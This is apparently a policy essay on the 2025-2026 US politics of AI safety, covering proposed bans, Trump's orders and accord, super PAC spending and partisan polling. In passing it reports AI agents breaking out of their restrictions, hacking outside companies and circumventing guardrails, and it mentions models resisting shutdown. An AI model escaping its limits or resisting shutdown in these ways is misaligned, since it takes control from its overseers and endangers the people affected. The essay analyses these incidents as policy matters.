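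The data center fight also has an uncertain connection to catastrophic AI risk. Sanders links the two in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft bill that would halt new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Its first finding cites experts' warnings of catastrophe. But a town that keeps a data center out has achieved its goal even if the company builds it in the next county and trains the same model there.

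### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter than the statement Bannon signed. The statement defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower threshold than outperforming all of them, and the sponsors' summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. On a loose reading, the ban could cover models already on sale. The bill's second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

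The October statement would allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met, whereas the bill would ban it permanently. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A slow agency could prolong the pause for years, while a president who dislikes regulation could appoint people who would end it quickly with weak rules.

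The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals would face prison terms, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

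Sanders and Casar argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI pledged to stop development if they could no longer operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They also say that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its agents had broken out of their restrictions. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

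The 3 September announcement named no Republican partner. Bannon's signature on the October statement shows that some conservatives accept a ban in principle, but a Republican legislator would find it hard to support a new federal department proposed by the country's best-known democratic socialist. Casar may find Republicans easier to work with on surveillance, where he has been looking for common ground with libertarians.

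### The letter from Trump's supporters and the order he signed

The populist conservatives tested their influence on Trump in May 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited access to it, and the White House was deciding how to respond. Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published it on 18 May. The signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The demand for approval goes further than Hawley's S. 2938.

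The signers compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. They warned that AI could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also attacked AI executives as "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Humans First also feared that AI would destroy livelihoods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

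WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that Bannon, Kremer and Toscano signed the letter along with around three dozen church leaders. But The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group critical of AI. The letter shows that safety advocates have allies among Trump's supporters, but not that those allies would have organized without them.

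Trump's officials had meanwhile spent weeks on a milder plan to let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the plan, and that executives were already traveling to Washington for the 21 May signing when Trump called it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump said, adding that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

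David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called Trump to object to the plan. Sacks had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose it, but he now worried that voluntary tests would turn into licensing. The administration was also divided. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the government's approval of new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him. Commerce officials and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests.

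On 2 June Trump signed a voluntary order without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that it gave the government 30 days to review a model. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the National Security Agency's director could use its vague terms against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "hastily dismantled" something similar in its first year.

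The populists got neither mandatory tests nor government approval. The investors didn't get everything they wanted either, because Trump created a review process, but the final version was close to what they could accept. The episode is better evidence of who had access to the president than of what Republicans thought. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could call him, while a source told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House.

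Populist conservatives try to disagree with Trump without breaking with him. Their letter praised his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", and Barron later predicted that Trump would come to understand what his base wanted. Trump's "hoax" post in September made this harder for them, as it did for Hawley.

### Campaign money in both parties

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

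Both networks have a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Public First supports Republicans through Defending Our Values and Democrats through Jobs and Democracy. AI money was therefore not tied to one party as union money is.

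By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups classed as pro-safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Contrary to the common picture, the industry's critics outspent it in this election, though much of their money also came from an AI company.

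The pro-safety total includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups whose strategy differs from Public First's. Gage describes their goal as making AI money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. They are seeking issue ownership for Democrats, meaning that the public would trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI. Public First believes both parties must own AI safety. If the two groups succeed, they could make Public First's strategy much harder.

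### The Alex Bores race

The most expensive fight was within the Democratic Party, where Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the state's frontier AI law, ran in a primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Estimates of Public First's spending for him range from about $12 million, in an article hosted by Encode AI, to Stan's $15 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) as finding that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

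Bores lost in June after the industry's network spent $8 million against him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network may have wanted mostly to frighten other legislators, but Encode's Nathan Calvin argued that the money spent supporting Bores undermined that effort. Bores was far behind when Leading the Future first attacked him, and he welcomed the attention. The result doesn't show whether the attacks caused his loss or helped him reach second place.

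Most of the candidates each network backed won their primaries. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, with two primaries still to come, and that Public First had lost only the Bores race out of 11. But a group that backs likely winners will have a good record whatever voters think of AI. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in reliably Republican districts, two of whom Trump had already endorsed. One of those two, Aaron Flint of Montana, lost in November.

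### Why the winners won

The general election results look contradictory until one sorts the candidates by party. Leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names these:

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |
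| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate had backed them. The clearest case is Florida's 25th district, where Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry, beat Singer, the Republican backed by the safety network. Voters there were much more likely to be choosing a Democrat, in a year when Democrats gained over 40 House seats, than siding with the industry on AI safety.

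Mike Rogers's defeat in Michigan is just as hard to interpret. Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate and a Trump ally, said in September that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up, as Basu reported. A pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, nevertheless spent about $1 million supporting him. His loss doesn't show that voters rejected caution about AI, or that they punished him for his backers. His statement is more useful as evidence about politicians, because a Republican in a swing state evidently saw some advantage, or at least little risk, in differing from Trump on AI.

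Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim the most impressive record, with all 11 of their general election targets losing. The count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar argument using a scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. But if 70 percent of House Republicans were boosters, roughly the share NOTUS found among those it classified, 15 of them picked at random would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight.

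The scorecard is more useful for comparing the parties. Newsweek found that their average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This supports the suspicion that the sharp party divide NOTUS found concerned AI in general more than AI safety. But members have cast few votes on frontier models, so the safety scores must be based largely on their statements.

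### AI's effect on votes

Pollsters disagree about how much AI mattered, partly because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also bases its headline on exit polling.

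Both results can be right. Voters seem to want action on AI but don't seem to choose candidates because of it. A voter who cared most about the cost of living could call data centers a major factor, perhaps because of electricity bills, without naming AI as the main reason for their vote. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

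Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise concludes that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. The best example is South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline", although Leading the Future's network had spent $4.8 million on Graham. But Andrews's advertisements also tied Graham to Trump and to the cost of living, so AI was one of several complaints even in that race.

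The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters were deciding only on data centers. The side opposing development won 40 of 41. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes show opposition that doesn't depend on a candidate's party, but not fear of catastrophic AI risk, since a person can vote against a data center because of noise, water or power bills while dismissing the idea that AI could cause extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

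Democratic candidates noticed this mood. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races. If repeated often enough, such advertisements could lead voters to see hostility to AI as a Democratic position, even while Republicans in the same towns vote against data centers.

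Politicians may act on the results whatever caused them. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, and predicts a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The Humans First letter asked for both. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and those Republicans will also have noticed that Public First's support did little to help most of their party's candidates.

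## Attempts to link AI safety to effective altruism, "doomers" and censorship

The 2026 elections gave Republicans little reason to champion AI safety. By then, Trump and his allies had spent two years encouraging them to distrust it, variously describing it as left-wing ideology, censorship, a trick to protect big companies, the project of a few rich donors, and a hoax. A voter who thinks safety rules protect OpenAI from its rivals may still want some other protection from AI, but one who thinks the danger is invented has no reason to want any.

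### Ideology and censorship, 2024 and 2025

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They pledged instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Conservatives could fairly call parts of Biden's order progressive. Its section on equity and civil rights told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing. The rule on frontier models, in a separate section, had nothing to do with race or political speech. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about their plans and safety test results. The Republican platform condemned the whole order, but Hawley, a conservative Republican, later built on this part of it by using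 the same threshold in S. 2938.

In Paris in February 2025, Vance also questioned the companies' motives, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", but said that not all safety concerns should be dismissed.

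House Republicans were already investigating the censorship charge. In December 2024, Judiciary Committee staff published a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. In March 2025 the committee's chair, Jim Jordan of Ohio, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with Biden officials. He did not write to xAI, the AI company of Trump's ally Elon Musk.

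In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name of the government office that tests frontier models from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. A month later Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

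### Sacks, Anthropic and the Pentagon

In October 2025 the attacks turned to Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

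The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei published his own rebuttal a week later, aligning himself with Vance, and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Because Anthropic was trying to persuade Republicans that it was nonpartisan, Hoffman's support could hurt the company as well as help it.

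The relationship got much worse in February 2026, during negotiations over a military contract. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic insisted the Pentagon not use its model Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court, and many agencies kept using Claude in some capacity.

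This dispute was about whether a supplier may limit what the government does with its product, and had little to do with whether AI might escape human control. In June a presidential memorandum banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens, and let the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. The administration adopted a weaker version of one of Anthropic's limits while denying Anthropic the right to impose it. Even so, the dispute made Anthropic an opponent of the president, and anyone who repeats the company's warnings now risks sounding like its ally.

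### The warnings of September 2026 and Trump's answer

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their products could threaten human existence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him" (Stan 2026, *'Panic-inducing'*), and published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development.

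The percentages are personal judgments, and no experiment could confirm them. But the speakers knew the systems well, and some of them were criticizing the companies that paid them. The warnings also followed several undisputed incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

Trump first responded on 13 September in Ireland, where he blamed "a lot of negative forces", as Basu reported. The next day he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation or his two impeachments. In the same post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). He mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" in another post, and compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate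 change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". Sacks had already blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

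Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump's comparison with climate change may prove to be the most consequential part of what he wrote, since it invited Republicans to treat AI risk like an issue on which most already had a party position.

Trump's allies then focused on Amodei. In late September Axios obtained a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. He or she listed Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who had been one of the movement's largest donors, but didn't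 tie them directly to Amodei. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary".

### Do shared donors make safety groups less independent?

The case against safety groups as a network has three steps:

1. A few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety.
2. Their money leads the people they fund to the same conclusions.
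3. Warnings from these people therefore deserve little weight.

Good evidence supports the claim about money. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows, placed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on congressional committees. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organization. That same year, Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to RAND, a think tank that helped the White House draft Biden's order.

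Anthropic also has ties to this circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange invested about $500 million the next year. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Several Biden officials later took jobs at the company, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic has recruited Republicans too, including Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, who joined its board in 2026.

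Anthropic has mainly replied by denying that its leaders belong to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not a member. These denials are a weak answer to the charge, since a person can reject a label and still share donors, friends and ideas with those who accept it.

The claim that money produces agreement is much weaker. People with ties to effective altruism have fought over whether anyone should be building frontier models at all. Anthropic builds them, and some of its fiercest critics think it should stop. People outside the network have reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so he could criticize the industry freely. Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and the evangelical leaders who signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence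 did not come from effective altruism either.

Ten reports funded by one donor are weaker evidence than ten from unrelated groups, because a donor can choose whom to fund and researchers know what their funder believes. Congressional staff should ask who pays for a fellow in their office. But shared funding doesn't show that a warning is a hoax, and it has no bearing on incidents that the companies themselves disclosed. Financial interests are also a reason to discount claims from the other side. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, who took a phone call from Trump about the "hoax" while on stage at a technology conference, sells the chips that AI companies need.

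Some Democrats are also suspicious of the network. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee complained to the government's standards agency about how it planned to fund outside research on AI safety, and questioned the quality of work in the field. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

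### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Sacks's regulatory capture argument holds only if leading companies ask for rules, the rules hurt their rivals more than them, and the companies ask for them because of that advantage.

Some leading companies have asked for rules. Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025. But the industry has also worked hard to stop rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed an earlier and stricter California bill in 2024. Federal disclosures for that year show that Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, although Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. In the 2026 campaign, Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing networks. These divisions are evidence against regulatory capture, because an industry trying to capture its regulators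 would presumably agree on what it wanted from them.

Whether rules hurt smaller rivals depends on how legislators write them. Moreno's letter put Anthropic's prospective value at close to $2 trillion, or about 42 times its revenue, which implies revenue of nearly $48 billion. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, Anthropic would lose about 0.01 percent of its revenue, while a startup with $50 million in revenue would lose 10 percent. Such a law would protect the largest developers from smaller rivals. But California's law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $5 million would be less than 1 percent. Amodei pointed to this exemption for smaller developers in his reply to Sacks.

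Open-source AI is a harder case for safety advocates. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, so a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, as the kill switch bills would, could effectively ban publishing a frontier model's weights. Companies that keep their weights private, such as Anthropic, would then have fewer competitors. A general slowdown would also tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Sacks is right to look at who gains from such rules, even if the rules are also good for safety.

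Sacks has much less evidence about motive. He suggests that worried companies should simply slow down, but this would test their sincerity only if one company slowing down made the world safer. If its rivals kept going, the company would fall behind and the danger would remain, so a sincere executive could refuse to slow down alone and still want a rule that bound everyone. Altman has accepted at least one sacrifice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was still seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

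Trump and Sacks also contradict each other. Sacks argues that companies want regulation because it would enrich them, while Trump claimed in a post that strong regulation would bankrupt them. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, so he evidently thinks the warnings are bad for business. Each complaint could be right about some rule or company, but together they don't describe a single scheme.

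### Is AI safety a way to control speech?

The censorship charge draws on the ambiguity of the word "safety". At social media companies, "trust and safety" teams decide which posts to remove. Chatbot developers use the word for aims ranging from refusing to help build a weapon to avoiding offensive jokes. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, apparently because of clumsy efforts to make its pictures diverse, and Google suspended the feature. Trump's "woke AI" order cites that kind of error. Conservatives had good reason to conclude that AI companies sometimes put progressive values into their products.

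Rules against catastrophic AI risk need not control political speech. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require safety plans and incident reports. S. 2938 lists the erosion of civil liberties among the harms that testers should look for. The Trump administration has also distinguished AI safety from control of speech. Its July 2025 plan promotes free speech in AI systems and prioritizes evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how models work internally), according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

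AI safety and censorship still overlap to some extent. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious is withholding information that a virologist may have a good reason to want. A more serious worry is that an agency that can block a model for safety reasons could use that power to extract political favors, for example by delaying approval until a company changed how its chatbot talked about the president. Safety advocates could reduce this danger by asking for narrow legal definitions, deadlines for officials and appeals to a court. The Senate draft of September 2026 included a right to go to court.

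Republican policy raises the same problem. The "woke AI" order makes ideological neutrality a condition of government contracts, and some official has to decide what is neutral. A company could build a separate model for the government, but changing the one everybody uses might be cheaper. The Pentagon dispute also shows that a president can put heavy pressure on an AI company without an AI safety law.

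### The charge of distraction

Critics on the left also attack AI safety, arguing that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has described such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that includes effective altruism and transhumanism, and traced the group back to eugenics. Many Trump supporters could endorse the title of The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*.

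*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lays out the distraction argument formally. The argument's main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, allows technology executives who favor self-regulation to dominate the policy debate, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and directs legislation at future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

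Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the link to investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply. More investment could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. As for executives, they were prominent among the signers of a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so were many academics and others with no company to protect. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't a neutral review either.)

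Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether news about catastrophic AI risks distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed different news about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. Politicians could still be distracted even if voters are not, because committees have limited time. But S. 2938 and the other Hawley–Blumenthal bills suggest that legislators who worry about extreme risks often want to regulate ordinary harms too.

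The charge from the left could lose safety advocates Democratic votes, but it is less likely to divide the parties, because most of the people who make it want more regulation of AI companies. A Democrat who finds talk of extinction self-serving can still vote for outside testing of AI models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

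- Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and make sure models don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

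Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. People worry about an AI takeover mainly because they fear a powerful model might not do so, so the accord Trump had signed included a precaution against something he called a hoax. The accord also mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

The commitments are weak, however, because the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells audits of AI systems, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the question is fair, because a company that can choose its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while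 Amodei called it only "a start". Left-wing critics could also cite it to support their claim that alarm about AI ends in self-regulation by executives.

Days after the signing, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes it as the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. This is a problem for people who want to ban superintelligence in the older sense, because a ban on "super intelligence" now sounds like a ban on all AI. Using "SI" is also an unusually clear sign of party loyalty, because it has no practical benefit for a politician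 except to show agreement with Trump. Moreno used the term throughout his letter to Amodei.

The accord was not the first time that the administration's acts were milder than its language.

| Date | Words | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance says he has not come to Paris to talk about AI safety | The United States declines to sign the summit's declaration |
| June 2025 | Lutnick complains of censorship under the guise of national security | The renamed institute keeps the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
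| July 2025 | Trump attacks "woke" AI | The AI Action Plan supports evaluations and biosecurity |
| June 2026 | The White House denies overseeing all new models | Trump creates a voluntary review and lets the National Security Agency decide which models it covers |
| September 2026 | Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax | Trump signs an accord on monitoring and outside audits |

The administration's actions fully matched its rhetoric only in Paris. Since then, it has repeatedly rejected the language of AI safety while keeping some of its methods, usually in the name of national security. Klare attributes the administration's more cautious turn in June 2026 partly to evidence of models circumventing their guardrails and partly to Anthropic's Mythos. Republicans who want to support testing can therefore cite Trump's own precedent, as long as they describe testing in his terms.

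### Risk, rules or messengers?

Until 2026, critics mainly attacked AI rules and those warning about the risks. The 2024 Republican platform opposed Biden's AI order, Vance objected to regulations that help incumbents, and Sacks criticized Anthropic. Trump went further in his September posts and denied the risk itself, but Republicans such as Johnson and Thom Tillis did not, and Moreno asked Amodei to talk more about national security.

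A Republican senator who objects to one AI rule may accept a different one, and a senator who distrusts Amodei may listen to a general or a pastor. Changing the rule or the messenger would not help if the party came to believe that AI posed no danger. Attacks on the messengers can still do a lot of damage, as the experiment with warnings about chatbot bias suggests, but people can distrust AI companies without distrusting everyone who shares the companies' fears.

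No study has measured how any of these labels affected public opinion. Polls taken before and after the "hoax" post can show whether views changed, but they can't identify the cause because the staff warnings, the hacking incidents and the campaign all came within the same few weeks.

The effect on politicians is easier to see, but mixed. Vance, Johnson and Moreno adopted parts of Trump's message. But in the week after the staff warnings, Solender found several new efforts by members of both parties, including a House caucus that wants to start work on a federal framework for AI. Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents two weeks after the posts. Some Republicans had evidently decided that they could disagree with Trump about AI risk, at least if they avoided confronting him directly.

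The effective altruism label probably has the least influence on voters. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, estimated in 2022 that well under a tenth of American adults had heard of it. Most voters would need the term explained before they could dislike it, which is perhaps why the memo emphasized shrimp. The label can have more influence on White House staff, donors and congressional aides, who know the movement and decide which experts get a meeting. According to Axios, White House officials had advised Anthropic months earlier against seeking a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and one explained that "Dario's a little too weird".

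## What surveys show about Republican and Democratic voters

Most Republican voters worry about AI and want stricter rules for it, and an even larger share of Democrats do. The gap is usually about 20 points, much smaller than the divide among members of Congress who speak about AI. The gap between the parties' voters widens sharply when pollsters ask about Trump.

Three polls from 2026 break down answers to several questions by party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

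| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 59 | 52 | 7 | Quinnipiac, March |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89 | 78 | 11 | Quinnipiac, March |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 78 | 61 | 17 | Quinnipiac, March |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80 | 61 | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos, October |
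| Very concerned about AI | 49 | 28 | 21 | Quinnipiac, March |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | 22 | AP-NORC, September |
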